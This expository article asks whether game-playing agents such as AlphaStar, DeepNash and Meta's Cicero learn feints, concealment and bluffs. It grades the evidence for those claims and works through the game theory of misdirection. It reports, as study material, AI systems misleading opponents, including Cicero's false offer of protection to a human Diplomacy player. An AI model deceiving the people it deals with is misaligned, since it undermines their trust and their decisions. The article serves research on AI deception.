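# Feints, misdirection and concealment learned by competitive game-playing agents

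## What the agents are and what would count as evidence

Computer programs that learn to win games by playing them sometimes learn tactics that mislead an opponent. The best-known claim of this kind concerns AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. According to *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues of AI systems that have misled people, AlphaStar learned to feint by sending forces to an area as a distraction, without a planned attack there.

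The claim needs checking because it rests on one news article. Park and colleagues cite only Kelsey Piper's Vox report of 24 January 2019, then say such skills helped AlphaStar outrank 99.8% of active human players. That ranking belongs to a version that DeepMind presented nine months later, and DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the January version as preliminary. The developers' scientific paper, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes AlphaStar's training and results at length and reports no feint.

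### How a game agent learns

An agent, in this field, is a program that receives observations from a game and returns actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In recent systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Vinyals and colleagues write AlphaStar's policy as

π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) = P[a_t | s_t, z]

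which gives the probability of each possible action a_t at time t. Here s_t stands for everything the agent has observed and done since the game began, z for a summary of a strategy from a human game (for instance, the order in which a player put up buildings), and θ for the weights. The program draws its action at random from these probabilities, so the same position can lead to different moves on different occasions.

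Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error to maximize a reward, a number the designers define. For AlphaStar the main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given once, at the end of the game. A second function, the value function, estimates from each position how the game is likely to end. Roughly, when a game goes better than the estimate, training makes the actions that led there more probable, and when it goes worse, less probable.

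The reward for winning does not measure the opponent's beliefs. Any feint learned from this reward was reinforced because games containing it ended well more often than the value function predicted. The signal is also crude, because a StarCraft II game contains thousands of actions and yields one result. A pointless march that happens to occur in a run of won games can therefore become more likely, along with the moves that won them.

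StarCraft II is also partially observable, meaning that a player receives only part of the information that fixes the state of the game. Under its fog of war, a player sees enemy units only where the player's own units can see. An agent therefore needs memory to keep track of, for example, an army that crossed a bridge a minute ago and has since walked out of sight. For this reason, AlphaStar's network contains a long short-term memory, a component that carries stored values from one step to the next. During training, the value function also received the opponent's observations, which made its estimates steadier, but the agent does not use that function in a match. The policy that plays cannot see the opponent's screen, so any prediction it makes about the opponent's reactions has to come from its weights and its own observations.

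Most of these agents train by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The Inquirer's *AlphaStar AI masquerades as human to squash fleshy Starcraft II players* quotes DeepMind's illustration from rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that prefers rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. DeepMind went further and built a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

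What an agent learns about misdirection depends heavily on its training opponents. A feint works well against an opponent that sends its whole army after every threat but gains nothing against one that never looks. Human players may react quite differently from the opponents the agent trained against.

### Feint, concealment and bluff

A feint is a visible action that suggests one plan in order to draw a response while the player carries out another. For example, a player marches a dozen soldiers across open ground toward the enemy's western base, and when the enemy's army goes to meet them, the player's main force attacks in the east.

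Concealment is hiding a fact or plan from the opponent without suggesting anything false. For example, a player might build aircraft in a corner of the map that the enemy has not scouted.

A player bluffs by acting as a player with a stronger hidden position would. In the board game Stratego, players see only the ranks of their own pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a program named DeepNash and shows it chasing an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, which is a 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout.

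Research on deceptive path planning, where an agent tries to reach a goal without giving the goal away, makes a similar distinction. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* separates denial, which hides key information, from deception in a narrow sense, which presents misleading information. Concealment is denial, while feints and bluffs are deception in this narrow sense. The two need different evidence. Fog of war hides every unit that has no enemy near it, so an unseen army is little evidence of what the agent learned. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent took a longer road only when the enemy could see the short one. The opponent has to see something for a feint to work, and the difficulty is showing what the visible move was for.

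### Why a recording rarely settles it

Suppose a replay shows an agent's squad heading west and, half a minute later, its army attacking in the east. A commentator will probably call this a feint, and may be right, but a change of plan or a retreat would look the same. The policy computes a new action at every step from everything observed so far, so the squad may have been on its way to attack in the west until a scout found the eastern base empty. Or the squad may have turned back from a defence that was too strong for it, and the army attacked in the east for an unrelated reason.

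It could also be noise. Random draws from the policy will occasionally send units somewhere useless. AlphaStar's units could also stray because it could not update their orders constantly. Vinyals and colleagues limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and it chose in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds. A squad still following an old order while the agent spends its actions on a fight elsewhere can look like a decoy.

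Strong agents sometimes make pointless moves. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) presents an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies over a grid and search for the enemy's base. It credits the agent with feints, and also reports a few games in which the agent got stuck in dead ends between mountains.

Viewers' expectations affect how they interpret recorded games. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), researchers showed volunteers a StarCraft II match between two human professionals and told them that one player was an AI with some flaws. The volunteers were generally convinced and tried to explain the "agent's" behaviour. The experiment did not test feints, but it shows how little a replay reveals about whether a player is human or AI. It seems just as easy to make the opposite error and read human intentions into an AI's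 moves. In a comment under Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, a reader complained that some YouTube commentators did this with AlphaStar's games and assumed that every odd move had an objective. That is one spectator's impression, but a viewer who makes this assumption could mistake a strange troop movement for a feint.

Sometimes the record does rule out a rival explanation. Park and colleagues also examine Cicero, an agent Meta built for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate by message. Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England before it offered to protect England, so a change of mind can't explain the false offer. AlphaStar sent no messages, so its replays contain no message log, and Park and colleagues offer no comparable argument for its reported feint.

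### What would separate a feint from its look-alikes

We could conclude that an agent misled its opponent if the agent had a plan before it made the visible move, the opponent responded to that move, and the response caused the agent's gain.

The plan is the hardest to examine. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that older chess programs combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions it reaches. An engineer can print out such a search and see which line of play the program preferred, but can't do this with AlphaStar. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar used no search-based planning and that its network learned to do some form of planning by itself.

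"Plan" therefore needs a definition that suits a network which issues one action at a time. A workable definition is that, when the squad leaves for the west, something already in the network makes the eastern attack likely, whatever the squad then meets. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small model trained to read a fact or a plan from an agent's internal activity. If a probe reliably identifies the eastern target as the squad sets out, over many games, a change of mind becomes a poor explanation. Researchers can also save the game at the moment of departure and run it from that point a few hundred times. If the eastern attack came from noise, the outcomes would scatter, and if it came from a change of mind, it would depend on what the agent saw along the way.

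An agent could meet all three conditions without reasoning about what its opponent believes. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes model-free misleading play, which an agent learns by trial and error, from model-based play, in which the agent works out what its opponent will infer and acts to shape that inference. It places most existing work on deceptive AI in the model-free class. Whether a model-free tactic that meets the three conditions counts as deception depends on how deception is defined.

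The opponent's response is easier to check, because a replay records where the opponent's units went and whether they ever saw the decoy squad. If they never saw it, it did not draw them away.

Measuring the gain requires an experiment. The agent plays many games from one saved position, and in half of them the game program hides the squad from the opponent until it attacks something. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in results comes from the opponent's reaction to seeing the squad. In an invented example, the agent wins 60 of 100 games when the squad is visible and 45 of 100 when it is hidden, a gap of 15 points. Chance alone produces gaps of about 7 points in samples of that size, so the result would be suggestive at best. With a thousand games in each condition, the chance gap falls to about 2 points, and a 15-point gap would be hard to dispute.

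A developer has the computing power to rerun games with the squad hidden, since AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at once for each learning agent. Outsiders can count marches in the replays but can't rerun the games, because the material that Vinyals and colleagues list as released contains replays, match data, pseudocode and details of the network's design, but no trained network.

### Four grades of evidence

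Few published cases come near that standard, and they miss it by very different distances. A four-step scale keeps them apart.

| Grade | What the record consists of | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An observer's remark | Whether the pattern recurs, and whether it was a feint at all |
| 2 | The developers' description or video | How often it happens, and how they chose the examples |
| 3 | Counts over many games | Whether the misleading act caused the gain |
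| 4 | A controlled test that the opponent's response to the misleading act caused the gain | Whether the agent models the opponent's beliefs, and where the tactic came from |

The Generals.io agent is at grade 2. Under the label "Feints and Sidesteps", its developers write that unexpected movements help to confuse an opponent when two armies meet or one chases the other, and they point to four replays. They do not say how often the agent sidesteps or whether the sidesteps fooled anyone. The Stratego example is also at grade 2, because the claim that the opponent took the Scout for a 10 is the developers' interpretation of the board, though it fits the moves well.

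Grade 3 is a real advance, but counting wins with and without diversions will overstate their value. An agent that is already winning has units to spare for a diversion, so diversions will turn up in won games even if they contribute nothing. Grade 4 removes this problem by changing only the misleading act. Evidence of a prior plan, from a probe for instance, is additional to the scale, because a test can show that a misleading move helps without showing that the network had already planned the follow-up move.

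### Found or copied

Even a feint that passes every test may not be the agent's own discovery, because some agents begin by imitating human players, who also feint. AlphaStar first trained to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded human games, all by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning it was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and in part of its training it received extra reward for following a strategy from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical to the agent's strength.

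A feint in AlphaStar's play could have three sources. The agent could have discovered it through reinforcement learning. It could have learned the feint by imitation and kept it during reinforcement learning because it won games. Or it could have learned the feint by imitation and kept it because of the penalty, whether or not it won games. In that last case, the agent might send the squad west as a human would when feinting, but in positions where the move serves no purpose.

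Comparing the finished agent with the imitation-only network would help show where the decoys came from. DeepMind also entered that network in online matches, where it ranked above 84% of human players. If it sends out decoys as often as the finished agent does, the habit came from people. If decoys are rare in its games and common in the finished agent's, reinforcement learning at least made them more frequent, and the next step is to check whether they drew any defenders.

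## Why hiding and misleading pay when information is hidden

Whether a decoy helps an agent win depends on how the opponent reacts, and in self-play the opponent keeps learning too. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a game small enough to solve by hand can show much of why hiding and misleading help.

### A feint game

An attacker gathers soldiers in plain view of base A. The soldiers can then strike A, or slip away and strike base B, which makes the gathering a feint. The defender sees them gather and has to commit before the strike, either responding at A or holding at B. The attacker's chances of winning, in numbers invented for the example, are these:

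| | Defender responds at A | Defender holds at B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Attacker strikes B (the feint) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. No fixed plan works well for either side. An attacker who always strikes A wins 40% of games once the defender adapts by always responding, and one who always feints wins 10% once the defender adapts by never leaving B. Both sides do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

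Let p be the probability that the attacker strikes A. If the defender responds, the attacker wins with probability 0.4p + 0.7(1 − p). If the defender holds, the attacker wins with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker does best by making them equal:

0.7 − 0.3p = 0.1 + 0.7p, which gives p = 0.6.

Now let q be the probability that the defender responds. A strike at A wins with probability 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q), and a feint with probability 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q). The defender makes these equal:

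0.8 − 0.4q = 0.1 + 0.6q, which gives q = 0.7.

At equilibrium, 60% of attacks on A are real and 40% are feints, the defender responds to 70% of them, and the attacker wins 52% of games. Game theorists call this win rate the value of the game. Neither side can improve on it by changing only its own strategy.

Being able to feint raises the attacker's win rate from 40% to 52%, since without feints the defender would always respond. Real attacks win as often as feints, because the defender, wary of feints, is not at A in three games out of ten. Any two actions that a player mixes at equilibrium must do equally well, because a player who found one of them better would use it more.

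This is a problem for anyone collecting grade 3 evidence, because counting wins in this attacker's games would show no advantage for feints, and a researcher might conclude that they were useless. The controlled test from the previous section would still detect the effect. If the defender never saw the soldiers at A and stayed at B, a strike at B would win only 10% of the time.

### What the defender believes

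Suppose the defender has met this attacker a thousand times and knows the odds. When soldiers gather at A, the defender correctly believes there is a 60% chance that they will attack there.

The defender still ends up in the wrong place in 46% of games. In 28% (0.4 × 0.7) the defender responds to a feint, and in 18% (0.6 × 0.3) the defender stays at B while the attacker strikes A. The attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty without causing any error in the defender's estimate, which is a problem for definitions of deception that require a false belief.

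*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008), a survey of games in which the same players meet repeatedly, shows that this result holds far beyond this game. A player who starts with a correct estimate of the odds and updates it by the rules of probability as the opponent moves will, on average, believe tomorrow what they believe today. The opponent can make the player's estimate too high on some days and too low on others, but cannot shift its average. Renault adds that the player must know the opponent's strategy to update this way. This condition matters for game-playing agents because a defender who has never met the attacker, or who met an earlier version of it, can be wrong.

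### Equilibrium play and exploitative play

The attacker's overall chance of winning, for any p and q, simplifies to

W = 0.52 − (p − 0.6)(q − 0.7).

An attacker who keeps p at 0.6 wins 52% of games whatever the defender does, but gains nothing extra from a defender with bad habits. Against a defender who always responds (q = 1), a real attack wins 40% of games and a feint wins 70%, so the best play is to feint every time. This is exploitative play, which departs from equilibrium to take advantage of a particular opponent's habits. It is risky because if the defender notices and starts holding at B, an attacker who still feints every time wins only 10%.

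A defender who always responds might believe that every show of force is real, or might have no belief about it and be following a rule learned in other games. The attacker gains 18 points over the equilibrium either way, so the size of the gain does not show whether the defender was misled.

### Bluffing in three-card poker

The mathematics of poker is similar to that of the feint game, although a poker player hides a card dealt by chance and the attacker hides a choice. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, simplified the game until he could compute every optimal strategy. The pack has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players, here called the opener and the replier, each put one unit into the pot as an ante and draw one card. The opener either bets one more unit or passes, and the replier then chooses between the same two options. If both bet or both pass, the player with the higher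 card wins the pot. If the opener bets and the replier passes, the opener wins it. If the opener passes and the replier bets, the opener can either match the bet or give up the ante.

A bluff here is a bet with the 1, which always loses when the cards are compared. At equilibrium, the replier always bets with the 3. If the opener passes, the replier bluffs with the 1 one time in three. When holding the 2, the replier matches a bet one time in three.

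The one third comes from the case where the opener holds the 2, passes and then faces a bet. The replier is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3, and bets every 3 and a third of the 1s, so one bet in four is a bluff. Matching the bet risks one unit to win the three already in the pot, so it breaks even when exactly one bet in four is a bluff. The opener would always match if the replier bluffed more often, and always give up if the replier bluffed less often. The opener correctly estimates that a quarter of these bets are bluffs, just as the defender's 60% estimate was correct.

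The opener has many equally good strategies. It can open by betting the 3 with any probability γ, provided it bluffs with the 1 with probability γ/3 and, after passing with the 2, matches a bet with probability (γ + 1)/3. Each of these strategies loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, which is the value of the game. When γ = 1, the opener always bets the 3 and bluffs with the 1 a third of the time. When γ = 0, it passes on every card, so passing reveals nothing about its card. Bluffing and concealment therefore earn the opener the same amount, and an agent that learned the game by trial and error could end up with either.

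The replier needs to bluff, even though bluffing with the 1 loses one unit on average, the same as passing. The profit comes in other hands, when the replier bets with the 3 and the opener, who can't rule out a bluff, matches. If the replier's bluffing strategies are removed from Kuhn's table of payoffs and both players adjust, the opener wins 1/18 of a unit per hand instead of losing 1/18.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. A replier who bluffs with the 1 loses the extra bet when the opener holds the 3. When the opener holds the 2 and gives up, the replier gains two antes by winning one instead of losing one. Once the bet is as large as two antes, the bluff no longer makes a profit, even against an opener who always gives up with the 2. Kuhn found that at this point the game has an equilibrium with no bluffing and a value of zero.

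*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a general rule for a raise of one unit into a pot of K units, based only on the pot size and the probability P that a player appears to have the better hand. That player should bluff with probability (1/(1 + K)) × (P/(1 − P)), and the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K). With two units in the pot and even odds, the bluffing probability is Kuhn's one third.

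### Keeping a secret over many rounds

A player with private information can mislead an opponent, but sometimes does best not to use the information at all. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, and an example in Renault's survey illustrates it with very small numbers.

A coin toss selects one of two games, and only one player learns which. In game a, the informed player scores 1 if they choose Top and the opponent chooses Left. In game b, they score 1 if they choose Bottom and the opponent chooses Right. Every other outcome scores 0, and the opponent loses whatever the informed player scores. The players choose simultaneously. After each round, both see the choices but not the score, then play the same game again.

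If they play only once, the informed player should choose Top in game a and Bottom in game b. The opponent has to guess which game it is and is right half the time, so the informed player earns 1/2 on average. In a long match the same policy does badly because the first move reveals the game. From the second round on, the opponent plays Right in game a or Left in game b, and the informed player earns nothing.

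The alternative is to hide the information by acting as though uninformed and tossing a fair coin between Top and Bottom in every round. This earns 1/4 per round whatever the opponent does. Over two rounds, both plans earn 1/2 in total. Over a hundred rounds, the coin toss earns 25 and the open plan still earns only 1/2. Renault shows that, in the long run, the informed player can't do better than 1/4 per round.

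In another of Renault's examples, the informed player earns zero in the long run by revealing either everything or nothing. The best strategy earns 1 per round by choosing Top with probability 3/4 in game a and 1/4 in game b, then repeating the chosen row forever. An opponent who sees Top correctly concludes that game a is three times as likely as game b. But the row indicates the wrong game one time in four, so the opponent can't act on it with confidence.

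Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both examples. Let u(p) be what the informed player earns per round by ignoring the secret when the opponent assigns probability p to game a. The long-run value is then cav u(p), the lowest concave curve that is never below u. (A concave curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points.) In the coin-tossing game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so the informed player gains nothing by moving the opponent's belief. In the other game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 and 1 at both p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, so the informed player gains by splitting the opponent's belief between those two points. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of the theorem to a wider class of payoffs than long-run averages. They showed that the informed player can still secure cav u(p), but that the game may no longer have a single value.

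### Why the enemy would look at a decoy

The feint game doesn't explain why the attacker would bother to gather soldiers at A. They gather there before every attack, so the defender learns nothing from seeing them and could ignore them without doing any worse.

In standard theory, an attacker gains nothing from a show of force that is free and that the defender sees perfectly. Suppose that a message naming target A made the defender even slightly more likely to go there. Every attacker would then name the target it did not plan to attack. The defender would learn to go to the other target, the attackers would switch, and the only stable result is that the defender ignores the messages. Economists call this babbling. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in the 1980s that free messages carry no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

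In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) avoid babbling by making the attacker use force to send a signal and, in most cases, by making that signal noisy. An attacker divides one unit of force between two places, a and b. The defender gets a report naming one of them, which is more likely to be a place where the attacker sent more force. The defender then divides an equal force. An attacker who cares only about a has a payoff equal to the force it sent there minus the force the defender sent there, so any force it sends to b as a decoy weakens its attack on a. The defender can't safely ignore the reports, because an attacker who expected them to be ignored would send nearly all its force to the real target, and the reports would then be accurate.

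The result depends on how reliable the reports are. Hendricks and McAfee set the threshold at reports that name a place with a probability equal to the share of force sent there, so if 80% of the army goes to one place, the report names it 80% of the time. If reports are less reliable than this, the attacker always feints, but only on a small scale, with most of the force at the real target. The defender favors the place named in the report and is sometimes misled.

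They count the Allied invasion of France in 1944 among these cases. The Allies created an imaginary army near Dover, with inflatable tanks and radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, and sent the real one to Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after the landings.

If reports are more reliable than the dividing line, small decoys no longer work. Large ones don't work either if the attacker uses them every time, because the defender will defend the place that the report does not name. The attacker has to randomize, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half the force to the decoy. If the reports always name the place with the larger force, the defender sends three quarters of the defence there. An attacker who cares only about a can send everything to a and earn 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Sending just under half to a and the rest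 to b earns about 1/2 − 1/4, which is also 1/4.

As a result, a defender with more accurate reports can be easier to mislead. The attacker who cares only about a earns about 1/2 when reports are nearly worthless, nothing when their accuracy is exactly at the dividing line, and about 1/4 when they are nearly perfect. Beyond the dividing line, the attacker gives up less to produce a false report as reports become more accurate.

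Video games with fog of war meet both of this model's assumptions, since scouting is imperfect and a squad marching west can't fight in the east. If the model carries over, an agent facing an opponent with poor vision should send a small decoy in nearly every game. Against an opponent with good vision, it should send no decoy in some games and use most of its army as one in others. Researchers could test this by changing how far units can see and retraining the agents, though a StarCraft II match has many places to attack and many moments to choose, while the model has only two places and one moment.

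*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) also starts from the D-Day deception, but it keeps messages free and noiseless and changes the assumptions about the players. In 2001 slides for the same work, Crawford explains that standard methods have difficulty accounting for lies to competitors because they assume that everyone's expectations are rational. His model lets some players be boundedly rational, meaning that they follow simple rules without working out what the other side will do.

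In the feint game, suppose half of all defenders are believers, who respond to every show of force, and the rest are rational. The rational defenders respond 40% of the time, which brings the overall response rate to 70%, and the attacker still wins only 52% of the time. By responding less often, the rational defenders protect the believers. If 80% of defenders are believers, the overall rate stays above 70% even if the rational defenders never respond. The attacker then feints every time, winning 70% against believers, 10% against rational defenders, and 58% overall.

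In Crawford's model, rational players in some cases exploit boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves. In other cases, as Hendricks and McAfee describe it, a rational sender's lie sometimes fools even a rational receiver.

A trained AI opponent can be boundedly rational in this way because it learned its reactions from a limited set of games. A human professional can be too, when facing a new kind of player for the first time.

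### What self-play should produce

None of these results requires the learning agent to think about its opponent or represent its opponent's beliefs. In the feint game, when defenders respond more than 70% of the time, feints win more often than real attacks, so training makes the attacker's network more likely to feint. When they respond less often than that, training makes real attacks more likely. Training adjusts the defender's network in the same way, based on how often attacks on A are real. If training settles, it can only settle at the equilibrium, where the attacker feints 40% of the time. A policy like AlphaStar's can play such a mixture because it samples its actions at random.

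Plain self-play, in which each side trains only against the latest opponent, can cycle here as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In the formula for W, the attacker's gain from raising p is proportional to 0.7 − q, and the defender's gain from raising q is proportional to p − 0.6. If both sides keep adjusting in proportion to these gains, the point (p, q) circles around (0.6, 0.7) and never gets closer. Training moves in steps that each overshoot the curve a little, so the circle widens until the strategies reach their limits. The attacker then feints in every game, and its win rate falls from 70% to 10% as the defender learns to hold at B. When the attacker switches to striking A in every game, its win rate rises to 80%, then falls to 40% as the defender learns to respond. The attacker then goes back to feinting, and its win rate returns to 70%.

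Plain self-play can cycle when no single plan is best and the equilibrium requires a mixture. Where a fixed plan is good enough, as in Kuhn's game with a bet of two antes, self-play can settle on that plan. When a mixture is needed, training against many earlier versions of the agent helps, because over a full cycle those versions average out to something near the equilibrium mixture. Fictitious play, an older method, uses the same idea by having each player choose the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the frequencies of the players' actions approach an equilibrium, although each player may still choose a fixed move at any one moment.

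Fictitious play is a good way to exploit a weak opponent whose habits don't change. In *Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game* (2009), 120 people played simplified poker against a computer that used either the equilibrium strategy or a fictitious-play algorithm meant to take advantage of poor play.

A penalty for straying from a fixed policy, like the one that tied AlphaStar to its imitation of human players, can also damp the circling. With a weak penalty, the strategies settle near the equilibrium, while with a strong one they stay close to how the humans played.

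A developer usually publishes one version of an agent, frozen at the end of training. If that agent feints in almost every game, training may have stopped partway through a cycle of strategies, at a point where feinting beat the most recent defenders. A researcher can test this by training a new defender against the frozen attacker. In the feint game, an attacker near the equilibrium would still win about 52% of games, while one that always feints would soon win only 10%.

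## AlphaStar in StarCraft II

In a standard StarCraft II match, two players start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on buildings that produce soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the match. Each player uses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

### What players can hide

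Because of the fog of war, a player has to scout, or send units across the map to learn what the enemy is making. After a scout leaves, the player's screen keeps an image of each enemy building as the scout saw it, but enemy soldiers disappear.

A player's buildings reveal their plans, because most advanced units require a particular building. For example, an enemy who finds a Protoss player's Dark Shrine knows to expect Dark Templars. These soldiers are permanently cloaked, so the enemy can't attack them without a detector nearby, such as the flying Observer. A player may therefore conceal the Shrine too, by building it in a remote corner.

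Players can also feint with buildings. A Terran player might let a scout see a bunker guarding the site of a second base, which usually means the player is investing in the economy, and then attack early instead.

Scouting can also give away information the scout was hiding, as Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*. He played StarCraft almost professionally as a teenager, and recalled playing few games in those years to avoid disclosing his strategies. Aumann and Maschler's informed player has the same difficulty, since using a secret tends to reveal it.

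### What AlphaStar took from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained one AlphaStar network per race to imitate recorded human games. From each game, they extracted a statistic, z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, together with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point. The network received z along with its observations, so it learned how people play when they follow a given strategy. In a tenth of the training, the researchers set z to zero so that the network also learned to play without a given strategy. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200.

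During reinforcement learning, the agent earned extra reward for following a human strategy, based on how closely it matched a z from a human game. The developers measured the match by counting the changes needed to turn one building order into the other, and the items that differed between the two lists of units and upgrades. Each of these rewards was active a quarter of the time. In the online matches, the agent had no z and chose its own strategy.

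The penalty for departing from human play used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions a. The result is zero when the imitation network's action probabilities match those of the agent in training, and it grows as the difference between them increases.

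This penalty probably does little to prevent feints. It compares individual actions, and a feint consists of orders that human players give all the time, such as moving a squad. It would do more to preserve feints that the agent had copied from human players.

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the agent with less human data to measure what that data contributed. They ran these tests on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and no exploiter agents. They rated the agents on an Elo scale, where a larger gap means the stronger player wins more often. A program that never acts rates 0, the game's built-in Very Easy opponent 418 and its Elite opponent 603.

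| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the statistic z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent did not reach the level of the Very Easy opponent. An agent that started from imitation and then trained without a penalty for departing from human play scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. The penalty added another 380 points, which corresponds to winning about 83% of games under the developers' formula.

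The ratings make it less likely that AlphaStar invented a feint from nothing, though they measure only strength and can't show which tactics came from people. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find the long sequence of steps needed to build flying units and use them well. A feint is hard to discover for the same reason. A squad sent west achieves nothing unless the main force attacks elsewhere at the right time, so an agent that finds only half of the tactic has no reason to keep it.

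### The league

After imitation learning, twelve agents trained together for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The developers regularly saved frozen copies of all these agents as further opponents, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

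Main agents played about half their games against frozen players, with the harder ones appearing more often. If x is the agent's probability of beating a given opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent was proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the schedule favors hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats nine times in ten gets 0.01. The agent would meet the first 25 times as often.

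An opponent that fell for every decoy would soon lose nearly every game and drop out of this schedule. The agent's remaining games would be against players that gave it trouble, so a feint would have to work on some of them to keep earning wins. If a main agent always sent its army after a decoy, a main exploiter could also learn to send decoys. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the developers added a copy of it to the league, where the main agents had to face it.

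The league also reduced the cycling that the feint game shows in plain self-play. Vinyals and colleagues looked for trios of players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found around 3,000,000 trios with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents, which DeepMind released for online play, are therefore less likely than the exploiters to have kept a habit of feinting in every game from an unfinished cycle.

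### Hidden attacks that the league dropped

DeepMind comes closest to describing concealment in its January 2019 account of an earlier league, which trained for 14 days and played only Protoss. It reports that early in training, agents favored very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. In a cannon rush, a player secretly builds defensive towers close enough to the enemy's base to fire on it. A Dark Templar rush depends on the cloaked units reaching an enemy who has no detector yet.

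DeepMind calls these strategies risky and says the agents discarded them as training progressed. Both rushes rely on an unprepared opponent, so they would lose their value as other agents learned to counter them. This is grade 2 evidence, with no count of how often the rushes occurred or how often they surprised the opponent. The agents could also have learned the rushes from the human games, since online players use both.

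In the same account, DeepMind mentions agents that sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the enemy's workers. DeepMind gives the purpose as economic damage, though a spectator might take the sacrifice for a diversion.

The developers later included a cannon rush among 17 strategies they used to test the October league. The main agents did not train against these test opponents, yet they performed better against them as training went on. An agent that copes with a cannon rush has learned to deal with concealment, but it may not use concealment itself.

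### The matches against professionals

In December 2018, the January version played five games against each of two professionals from the same team, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. TLO usually plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, while MaNa is a Protoss specialist. DeepMind drew the agents without replacement from a mixture of the league's best strategies, so the professionals kept meeting new opponents and had little chance to learn any one agent's habits.

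The January agents also saw more at once than their opponents could. A human player sees a small part of the map on the screen and has to move the camera to see the rest, but the agents received a list of every enemy unit in view of any of their own units. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who followed professional StarCraft, writes that a human has to notice a faint shimmer on the screen to spot a cloaked unit, while the agent's input listed a Dark Templar, marked as cloaked, with its position. When MaNa tried Dark Templars in one game, AlphaStar started building Observers as soon as the Templars came into its range.

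The October version had to move a camera around. According to Vinyals and colleagues, a cloaked enemy appears in the agent's list of units only when the camera is on it, and without a detector the agent gets little information about the unit. The agent still doesn't have to spot the unit's shimmer, because any cloaked unit in the camera's view has an entry in the list.

In training, both sides used the same interface, which made the shimmer of cloaked units impossible to overlook. Cloaking was therefore less useful in the league than against people, which could be another reason the early Dark Templar rushes died out. Fog of war worked normally, so agents could still conceal buildings and distant armies.

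Spectators attributed AlphaStar's victories to its control of its units and did not mention misdirection. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* describes the fourth game against MaNa, who had built Immortals, the usual counter to AlphaStar's Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into squads, attacked from three sides at once, and used their short-range teleport to pull damaged ones out of danger. One of the commentators, a strong Protoss player, said that no human could do this. Irpan writes that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute but reached 900 or even 1,500 in short bursts.

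In this game, each squad that advanced, fired and withdrew did damage while it was in range. That damage is enough to explain the squads' movements, although such movements can look like feints.

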